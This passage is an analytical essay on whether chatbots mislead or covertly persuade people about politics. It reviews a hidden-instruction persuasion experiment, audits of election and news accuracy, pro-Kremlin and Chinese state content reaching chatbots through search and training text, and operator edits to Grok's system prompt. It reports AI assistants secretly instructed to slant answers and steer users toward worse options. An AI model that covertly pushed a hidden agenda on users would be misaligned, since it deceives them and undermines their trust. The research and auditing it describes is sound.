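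Users with the altered assistant were slightly more likely than the control group to say that it seemed biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they still reported as much trust in it as everyone else and used it as often during the study.

### Why the hidden argument did so little

An assistant can hide an argument only in conversations where the subject fits. People in the altered group held about 65 conversations each, and the assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of them. Other political subjects would have offered even fewer chances. The war in Iran came up in 0.7% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems and 4.5% for everyday questions about money and work. An assistant that forces a subject into unrelated conversations is conspicuous, as Grok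 was when it brought up "white genocide" in replies about baseball.

This exposure limit explains only part of the result. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who received at least one argument for the assigned side because of the hidden instruction. That is twice the average for the whole group, but only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People who never received the argument therefore account for a factor of two in the roughly tenfold gap between hidden and open persuasion. The remaining factor of five comes from the smaller effect on those who did receive it.

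The hidden arguments were also short. The sentences that mentioned basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the arguments against the policy began by conceding its benefits. The effect of the hidden arguments may also have faded, because someone in the altered group might have seen the last one weeks before the final survey, while the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. Among people whose conversations gave the assistant a chance to make the argument in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving it was 0.14 standard deviations. These people used the service differently from the rest, so the comparison is only suggestive.

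Hearing the argument more often did not seem to make it more persuasive. The researchers used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the assistant the most openings to argue. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to receive more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further.

It is also unclear whether trust mattered. The effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted the service beforehand and 0.021 among those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

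The researchers kept their instruction restrained to avoid suspicion, and changed only the system prompt. A bolder instruction, post-training for persuasion, or a search tool that favoured certain sources might have had more effect. On the other hand, they chose an easy issue, paid people to keep talking, and added features to create openings. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people they invited enrolled, and those who did had agreed to a study that might show them persuasive material. The sample was also more Democratic and politically engaged than voters in general.

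### When the user raises the subject

Velez and colleagues conclude that chatbots may be less able to persuade people covertly than many fear. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise thinks it may be hard to turn persuasive ability into real influence. The field experiment supports them well on unsolicited political argument. But when someone asks a chatbot whether a photograph is genuine or whether crime has gone up, the operator does not have to wait for a chance to raise the subject, and the slanted material can fill the whole answer instead of two sentences at the end of a reply about something else.

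A side experiment in the same study comes closer to that situation. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of the 4,423 people enrolled, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media benefits mental health and to steer its web searches towards evidence for that view. For the other half, it gave a balanced account. The slanted assistant moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.101, and after about nine weeks it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

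One of the five survey questions, whether scientists agree that social media harms mental health, was close to a question of fact. Agreement was 0.187 standard deviations lower among people who had used the slanted assistant, and about 0.1 lower eight weeks later. So a hidden slant lasting little more than a week changed what people thought experts believed. None of the other four questions still showed a clear effect by the eighth week. However, the researchers had not registered the experiment in advance, and they tested several questions at once. Scientists also do disagree about social media, so some users may have ended up with a more accurate view.

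People who ask for advice may be even easier to mislead. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people consult an AI adviser about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some advisers were secretly meant to promote a worse option. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), these advisers shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Yet at least three-quarters of the people who consulted them called them helpful. The researchers invented the decisions, and people might take more care with their own money.

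None of these experiments measured what happens when people ask a trusted chatbot a factual question of their own and get a secretly slanted answer. The main part of the field experiment measured attitudes to a policy, and someone can believe a false claim about what basic income costs and still support it. Beliefs about facts could therefore have changed more than attitudes did, or they could have changed less, because facts are often easier to check than opinions.

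Exposure is still limited in another way, because a slanted answer reaches only the people who ask the question. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in late September 2026, which found that elections or voting came up in 0.51% of them. If those conversations were spread evenly among users, about a third of the people who had 80 conversations over eight weeks would have had at least one about the election. A few people who follow politics closely probably account for many of them, though, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change. But a rumour in the news can lead many people to ask the same question in the same week, which an average over all subjects doesn't capture.

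### What a one-point shift could do to an election

A shift of one percentage point means that one in every 100 people the assistant argued with switched sides. The assistant in the study argued against each person's existing view, so across an electorate many of these changes would cancel out. A real manipulator would argue for only one side, and could win over only people who started on the other.

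Suppose 100 million people, evenly divided beforehand, vote in a referendum, and the hidden arguments work as well on each side as they did on average in the study. The number of votes the arguments would change depends on how many voters use the altered assistant.

| | Low end of the interval | Best estimate | High end of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift among opponents who use the assistant | −1.6 points | 1 point | 3.7 points |
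| Votes gained if every voter uses it | −800,000 | 500,000 | 1,850,000 |
| Votes gained if three in ten voters use it | −240,000 | 150,000 | 555,000 |

Each vote that changes sides alters the margin by two, so the best estimate in the last row is a change in the margin of 300,000 votes, or 0.3 percentage points. That would reverse only a very close result. At the high end, the margin would change by about 1.1 points. At the low end, the manipulator would lose votes by running the campaign.

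The interval includes zero, so the vote question alone cannot show that the hidden arguments changed any votes. The evidence that the arguments had some effect comes from the three-question scale, which records small changes of opinion that a yes-or-no count misses. The researchers would have needed about seven times as many people to distinguish a one-point shift in votes from zero.

Open persuasion could have the same effect while reaching far fewer voters. If one conversation moves people by 21 points, a chatbot could match a one-point shift among all opponents by talking to about one in 20 of them. If the effect fades as much as Hackenburg and colleagues measured over a month, the chatbot would have to talk to about one in eight. But those people would have to agree to the conversation, and many would realise what the chatbot was doing.

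Tadepalli finds no evidence that AI has had large effects on what people believe, and argues that such effects should be visible by now if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in experiments, since every campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. This is a good argument against effects of 10 or 20 points across an electorate, but a weak one against a change of 0.3 points in the margin, which is well within the error of an ordinary opinion poll.

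Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and watch for changes in its answers, since any hidden slant has to appear there. Their own assistant would have been hard to detect this way, because it argued for basic income with some users and against it with others, and only when the conversation offered an opportunity. A chatbot that gave everyone the same false answer to a question would be much easier to detect.

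## Tests of deployed systems: accuracy and contamination from outside

The experiments described so far mostly used chatbots that researchers had told to inform, persuade or mislead. Researchers measure how often the products people use are wrong by putting the same questions to several of them and grading the answers. Tests of this kind in 2025 and 2026 gave failure rates from 5% or less to 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers asked and what they counted as a failure.

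### How a test works

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism, tested six models on American election questions in June 2026 (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). After consulting election officials, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states, on subjects such as registration and postal voting. They added five leading questions per state that assumed a false or misleading claim, for instance about noncitizens voting. Each model answered every question in English and in Spanish with web search on, which produced 2,400 answers.

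For the ordinary questions, the researchers used official sources to determine what a complete answer would contain. A language model then flagged possible mistakes, and seven analysts graded the answers. Of the English answers, 71% were accurate and complete. Another 16% were accurate but left out something a voter might need, such as a required step. The remaining 12% were outdated or wrong. Meta's model, Muse Spark, twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The failure rate is 12%, or 29% if omissions count as failures.

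The same models did much better on the leading questions. All six refuted the false claims at high rates, and none affirmed them more than 4% of the time. On their own, these results would make chatbots look very reliable about elections. Journalists and officials have written a great deal about noncitizen voting, but a new rule on postal ballots may appear on only a few official pages, next to older pages that still give the previous rule.

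No test draws its questions at random from everything people ask. Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of ordinary questions wrong and 35% of questions about planted rumours. If one question in 100 is about such a rumour, the chatbot is wrong about 2.3% of the time overall, but a researcher who asks only about rumours will report 35%. Both figures would be correct, but 2.3% is a better guide to a typical answer, and 35% is a better guide to a week when everyone is asking about the same rumour.

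ISD chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so its figures probably overstate the national error rate. It also asked each question only once, so it could not distinguish errors that every user would see from errors that only some would see. In the jury theorem, this difference determines whether a wrong source can tip the majority. It matters less for voting rules, because someone who misses a deadline loses their vote whether or not others got the same wrong date.

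### Voting rules before the midterms

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents results from a larger test, which the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good ran through the 2026 campaign. The test took its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to stay close to what voters type. By late October it had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races from seven AI products. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

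In the test, Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four, and ChatGPT's one time in ten. McQue reported in November that Anthropic had told NPR some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test went through Anthropic's developer interface. The non-profit replied that it had got similar results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

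Anthropic's objection also applies to ISD's test, because ISD accessed five of its six models through developer interfaces. ChatGPT's model also did much better than Claude's in this test, with 89% of its English answers accurate and complete, compared with 64% of Claude's. The two tests used different questions and ran months apart but found similar overall shares of wrong or outdated answers (12% and 13.9%), which makes it less likely that either figure is due to the particular questions chosen.

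In both tests, questions in Spanish got worse responses than questions in English. In ISD's test, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, but 55% of Spanish answers were, mostly because the Spanish answers left out more information. Gardner reports that 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A refusal doesn't mislead voters, but they still have to find the answer elsewhere.

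Chatbots also answered election questions badly in 2024. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, expert testers judged about half of the answers inaccurate, including one from Meta's Llama 2 that told Californians they could vote by text message. The newer results look much better, but the questions and graders were different, so the comparison is only a rough measure of progress.

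### How news organisations grade the answers

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test how AI assistants answer questions about the news. For the resulting report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

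The journalists were right to care about sourcing, since readers cannot check an answer that credits the wrong article. But an answer with a bad citation can still be true, so the 45% does not mean that nearly half of the answers would have given readers a false belief. The journalists also worked for organisations that compete with AI products for audiences, which doesn't make their grades wrong but is a reason for outsiders to repeat the exercise.

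Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots' answers about the news, tested four chatbots on more than 3,100 questions by an even broader standard. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The share with a factual error was 36%, and 52% for Grok, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

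| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Voter questions in English (de la Fuente and colleagues) | Wrong or outdated | 12% |
| The same answers | Wrong, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
| Voting logistics (Gardner) | Wrong or outdated on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| News questions (EBU) | Major accuracy problem | 20% |
| The same answers | Significant problem of any kind | 45% |
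| Election questions (Bloomberg) | At least one factual error | 36% |
| The same answers | Failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

Counting the answers that contain at least one error also penalizes long answers more than short ones. If each statement in an answer has a 3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with five statements has about a 14% chance of containing an error, and one with 15 statements has about a 37% chance.

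Scores go out of date quickly. Gemini did worst in the broadcasters' test, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. A year later, a newer version came second in ISD's test, with 84% of its English answers accurate and complete. The EBU and BBC had already noted improvements since an earlier BBC study, but warned that the two sets of results were not directly comparable. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the figures from October 2025, although the companies had since replaced many of the models tested.

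### False stories from China, Iran and Russia

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested whether AI products repeat falsehoods that foreign governments are spreading. They took 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had pushed since December 2025. For each story, they wrote a neutral question, such as "did this happen?", and a leading one that assumed the story was true. They put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

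An answer counted as a debunking if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere and reached the right conclusion. It was a complete failure if it did none of these, and muddled if it did only some. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports 12 complete failures in 180 answers, or 7%. The rest, nearly a fifth, were muddled. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The chatbot didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

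Search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages of results, or 15%. NPR counted a page as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. A page with one good link among several bad ones passed, even though the user would still have had to choose the good one, so this measure may understate the chatbots' advantage. But one of the four search engines was Yandex, which is Russian, and Google users may not face the same risk. The test also covered only 15 stories, so a few difficult ones could account for many of the failures.

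The AI summaries above search results did worse than chatbots or ordinary links, though they still debunked most of the stories. Google's summary appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and was mostly right. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed, while DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Far more people use Google than Bing, so the average across the three products understates the accuracy of the summaries most people see.

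Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare. The second objection is fair for an estimate of how often a typical search goes wrong, but people are most likely to ask about a false story while it is spreading, and such questions may not be rare then. Microsoft said its answers were grounded in search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had failed on, Bing stopped showing summaries for them, but this doesn't show how it would handle new stories.

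Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support in the cited pages. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a study for The New York Times in which 37% to 56% of answers were unsupported. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the first figure is a share of claims and the second is a share of answers. If one claim in nine lacks support, an answer with four to seven claims has roughly a 37% to 56% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. Most of the unsupported claims may still be true, but readers cannot confirm them by opening the links.

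### Two routes into an answer

Outsiders can get a false story into a chatbot's answer through retrieval or through training text. With retrieval, a single page can be enough if it closely matches the question and no better page competes with it. The page can affect answers within hours of publication, but it stops doing so once the search tool drops it or ranks better pages above it. Because the answer may cite the page, others outside the company have some chance of tracing the error.

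False statements in training text affect a chatbot's answers more slowly. A model learns from an enormous number of pages, so one false article usually makes little difference, but thousands of copies may make more. The chatbot can then repeat the false statement without a citation, even when it doesn't search the web, and may keep doing so until the developer releases a new model. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese than when they asked in English. The same pattern appeared for other countries with little media freedom. A government that controls its country's press can evidently influence models trained on that press coverage, whether or not it intends to.

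Chatbots' answers about a petition in Taiwan show how much the question's language and the available pages can matter. Chinese state media and related accounts had spread inflated numbers of signatures against President Lai Ching-te. When NPR's researchers asked about the petition in English, ChatGPT answered that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media, not audited data. But when NewsGuard asked in Mandarin how many people had signed, DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had. Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, one of 13 fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls. Few independent reporters are likely to have counted the signatures, so this was close to a data void, and outlets in two countries seemed to confirm the same invented number.

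### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to exploit these routes is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites publish millions of articles a year but attract few human readers, which led some researchers to suspect that the sites were aimed at search engines and AI systems. Lawfare describes the broader problem as state-backed outlets imitating legitimate media in the text that models use.

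In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network in about 33% of their answers. It tested them only on 15 claims the network was known to have spread, so the figure does not show how often chatbots repeat such claims when answering questions about Russia or Ukraine in general. NewsGuard's method also makes failure more likely. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), its regular monitor presents each claim to the chatbots in three ways, including with leading questions. In the third, the tester poses as someone who wants help spreading the claim.

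Later that year, academic researchers ran a smaller test of four chatbots and found a much lower rate. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to sites in the network, often with a warning that the claims were unverified. The chatbots tended to refer to these sites when asked about obscure claims that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers concluded that such gaps in coverage, called data voids, were a better explanation than a successful campaign to manipulate the models.

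The two results are compatible. A chatbot can repeat planted claims often when asked about them specifically, and seldom when asked general questions about the war in Ukraine. The explanations also overlap, because a network that publishes millions of articles will sometimes be the first or only source on an obscure claim, whether or not its owners intended to reach AI systems. Still, the remedy depends on which explanation is right. Developers would have to keep the network's pages out of their training text and search tools if sheer volume could change answers on well-covered subjects, but if the network succeeds only in data voids, journalists can do much to counter it by publishing accurate reports on those subjects.

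Later measurements mostly fit the data-void explanation. NPR checked the chatbots' citations against several lists of state-controlled and state-aligned sites, including lists of Russia-affiliated websites from the French government and the Finnish company CheckFirst. AI answers cited such sites about as often as ordinary search results linked to them. This suggests the chatbots had much the same weakness as the search engines they depend on. But Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed than in answers that debunked the story, so these sources may have done some harm even though they were no more common than in search results.

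Morgan Wack and other researchers looked at false stories with little credible coverage. According to Abu-Fadel, models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of those that none had. The difference would be expected if a fact-check supplies accurate information that was otherwise missing. But fact-checkers may also prefer stories that are easier to disprove, which models would reject more often anyway. An exploratory part of the study suggested that fact-checks entering the training text could improve later answers, so corrections may influence models by the same slow route as propaganda.

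Two other figures that look more alarming need context. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) quotes a report from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, which found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of answers about global conflicts. The report looked at how often chatbots cite state-aligned media, which they may do to report a government's position or to reject it, so citations alone don't show that an answer was false. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that NewsGuard's monitor found chatbots returning false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over that year, chatbots gained web search and declined fewer questions, changes that Axios notes made them more useful for some questions but also more likely to spread misinformation.

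NewsGuard's 2025 test and NPR's tested chatbots differently, so the fall from 33% in the first to 7% in the second doesn't prove that the problem has nearly gone. NPR's 7% covers only complete failures, and NewsGuard might have counted some of the muddled answers as repeating the claim. NPR also left out questions that imitate a propagandist. About a quarter of the chatbots' answers in NPR's test were not clear debunkings.

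### Better evidence, better answers

If bad or missing pages cause many of the errors, giving a model better pages should help. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes how Matthew DeVerna and colleagues tested this. They asked 15 models to predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 political claims, on its six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

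The researchers scored the models using macro F1. For each rating, F1 combines two proportions: how many of the claims a model gave that rating really had it, and how many of the claims with that rating the model found. Macro F1 is the average over the six ratings, and a perfect score is 1. Random guessing would score about 0.17 at best. The models scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3 when relying on what they had learned in training, so some did no better than random guessing. The scores are low partly because a model must match the exact rating. It gets no credit for calling a claim "False" when PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire", although either rating would tell a reader the essential point.

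More advanced reasoning raised scores by only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's had trouble finding useful pages. The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave the models the most relevant ones with each claim. The best score was 0.90 with the summaries and 0.27 without them.

This shows that models can use good evidence when they have it, but not that they can fact-check a new claim. The summaries came from the articles that had determined the ratings, so someone had already done the original reporting. For a rumour that began an hour ago, neither a curated database nor the rest of the web would contain that reporting, and the best answer would be that nobody has established the facts yet.

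Choosing reputable websites is not enough either. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between the kinds of sources a model cited and the accuracy of its answers about voting. Reputable sources can be out of date, such as an official page listing a deadline from the last election, and DeepSeek relied on outdated information in 20% of its English answers. A curated collection also gives whoever selects it influence over every answer. In the Stanford test, nearly 99% of the sources that search-enabled models cited were credible by NewsGuard's ratings, but they leaned to the political left, even when PolitiFact was excluded. The researchers could not tell whether the lean came from the models, the search tools or the supply of credible reporting.

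### From wrong answers to false beliefs

These tests can't show whether anyone believed an answer, because the researchers asked the questions themselves and already knew what was true. A real user might notice that a date looked wrong, open another page, or not care enough to remember the answer. A 14% error rate therefore doesn't imply that 14% of users end up misinformed, and a test in which 75% of answers are right doesn't show how many people learned something or how many held the false belief to begin with.

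*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised study in the United Kingdom that measured beliefs directly. Most of the researchers worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They began with a survey after the general election of July 2024. According to AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, about one voter in eight had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote.

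The researchers then had 1,147 people rate true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person researched two of the four subjects, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again. Researching a subject made people believe the true statements more and the false ones less. In the researchers' statistical model, the gain from research was 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02 in the chatbots' favour, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective, but the best estimate is that the two were about equally effective. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users.

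In a second experiment, with 1,711 people, researchers told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen position or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people learned. This is surprising, given how far persuasive chatbots moved people's views in the experiments by Costello and Hackenburg and their colleagues. One possible explanation is that people researching a subject steer the conversation towards the facts they want. Some persuasion may also have gone undetected, because the positions were random and shifts towards the truth in some conversations could have cancelled out shifts away from it in others.

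The main result is good evidence that ordinary chatbots can inform people about politics roughly as well as search does, despite the error rates in tests of deployed systems. But reliable material is plentiful on the four subjects tested, which did not include anything like a petition in Taiwan. The chatbots also lacked the web search that newer products use, so they could not retrieve newly planted pages.

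## Cases in which owners or governments changed the answers

The company that runs a chatbot can change its answers directly, while outsiders who plant false pages cannot be sure the chatbot will ever retrieve them. A government can order the company to change the answers, or make the change a condition of a contract. The best-documented cases involve Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

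### Grok from February to May 2025

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, users who asked it to show its reasoning about who spread misinformation found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat traces the screenshots to an X user called Wyatt Walls. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction. As Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*, reports, he said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that the company removed it as soon as people pointed it out.

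The instruction specified which sources Grok should leave out, without dictating a conclusion, so a user would have seen an ordinary answer with no sign that anything was missing.

Removing the instruction did not fully restore the old answers. *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), from the technology news site The Decoder, describes tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The site suspected that xAI had retrained the model or was using some other control, but an ordinary update or different search results could also explain the softer answers. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such controls.

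At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok account that replies to people on X. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a debunked claim that Musk had promoted, in replies about a baseball player's salary, the name of a streaming service and a picture of a dog. New York Times reporter Aric Toler documented the replies the same day. The episode lasted a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

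The altered prompt seems to have controlled the subject of Grok's replies better than their content. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes one reply that called the claim "highly debated" but added that South African courts and officials had described it as "imagined". In the same week, Grok also produced text doubting that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. The Decoder suggests this was a side effect of an instruction to distrust mainstream accounts, but the evidence for that instruction is Grok's description of its prompt, which could be false.

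xAI said the next day that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had got around the company's review process. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff watch for bad answers around the clock.

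xAI never published the altered prompt itself. In The News Minute's *Grok’s ‘white genocide’ responses show how generative AI can be weaponized*, a group of computer scientists report that researchers got similar replies by adding a short instruction to treat the claims as true and cite the song "Kill the Boer". An employee with access to the prompt would have needed no special skill to do the same.

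### Three episodes in July 2025

In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it told a user that right-wing violence in the United States tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI instructed Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI was by then publishing Grok's prompts, so The Verge could report the new wording by July 7. A day later, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described complaints about Grok's answers, including one that called electing more Democrats "detrimental".

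On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Many observers blamed the new line about political incorrectness. But according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that a code update late on July 7 had accidentally given Grok a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours until the company took the bot offline. If so, anyone reading the published prompt that day would not have found the instructions that caused this behavior.

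The third episode began with the release of Grok 4 on July 9. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) credits the programmer Simon Willison with discovering, within days, that the model looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. xAI said in a statement (reproduced in Willison 2025) that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. By xAI's account, nobody had told Grok to consult its owner, but the effect on users was much the same as if someone had. The company changed the prompt to stop this behavior.

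The New York Times later measured how much the prompt changes had affected Grok's answers. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from a University of Chicago research centre, using the system prompts that xAI had published on different dates. With the May 16 prompt, Grok would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With a July prompt, it answered that the data pointed to the left, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

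By July 11, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues (FlowingData, 2025). A company can change a chatbot's politics in an afternoon by editing its prompt, but it can't precisely control the result. A version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions gave answers closer to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which is further evidence that the prompt was responsible.

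### Grok's choice of candidates in October 2026

On October 21, 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections, the research group Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races. The researchers asked each question three times with web search on and told the models to name one candidate without hedging. The full results can be calculated from figures in *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026).

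| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Anyone else | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

GPT chose the Democrat in 75% of all its answers, and Grok chose the Republican in 66%. News reports gave these figures as 97% and 92%, which exclude refusals and choices of other candidates.

The two models' preferences seem to have come from different sources. Convovo repeated the test on 30 races without web search. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of them, while Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference came largely from its weights, the numbers it learned in training, while Grok's depended on what it searched for and found. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok referred to a conservative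 Christian voter guide in 39% of its answers and to the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%.

This does not show that xAI wanted Grok to recommend Republicans. The company chooses the search tool, but the model writes its own search terms, and conservative groups may publish more voter guides that answer the question directly. Convovo also found that a request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (words or parts of words) that users could neither see nor remove. Seventeen months after xAI promised to publish its system prompts, outsiders could not tell whether these were political instructions or directions for using the search tool.

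OpenAI objected that ChatGPT is objective by default and that the test did not reflect normal use. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps did refuse to answer the same question, although Parikh said that simple rewording produced similar recommendations. A forced choice is also an odd test of an information source, because no fact settles whom a person should vote for. The test is better evidence of which way a model leans when forced to choose than of what voters usually read.

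### Chinese rules on what chatbots may say

China regulates chatbots' answers by law. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or that damages the country's image. Providers must also make their answers more accurate, but they have little reason to defend an accurate answer that officials might call subversive.

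A technical standard from February 2024 turned these principles into a test. Each provider must keep a list of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The provider must also keep a list of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of that list. A company therefore has to train its chatbot to give acceptable answers about politics, because a chatbot that avoided the subject altogether would not comply.

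*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, 2026) compared Chinese and foreign models' responses to 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. The answers the Chinese models did give tended to be shorter and were more often inaccurate. The gap remained when the researchers asked in English, so Chinese-language training text is unlikely to explain all of it. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the law, because Chinese companies differ from foreign ones in other ways, but the standard calls for refusals like these. When most people already accept the official account of an event, a refusal leaves that account uncorrected.

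This censorship also affects people outside China, because developers elsewhere build products on Chinese models that anyone can download. These developers can retrain a model to remove the censorship, as the American search company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025, but only if they know it is there and are willing to pay for the work.

### State media in training text

The *Nature* study mentioned earlier found that models described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. That finding alone does not show that state-controlled media caused the difference, because people writing in Chinese might describe the government more favourably for reasons unrelated to propaganda, and a model would learn this from them.

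The researchers therefore took a model whose weights are public and trained it further on text from Chinese state media. Its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more positive, which shows that such text can cause this shift. They also found large amounts of state-coordinated text in public Chinese-language datasets of the kind developers use for training, and signs that commercial models had memorised phrases from it.

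If a state publishes a lot of text for free and suppresses competing accounts, its version of events will be overrepresented in the text developers collect for training. Developers could correct for this by removing or down-weighting state media, but then they would be deciding which governments' accounts to trust.

### The American order against "woke AI"

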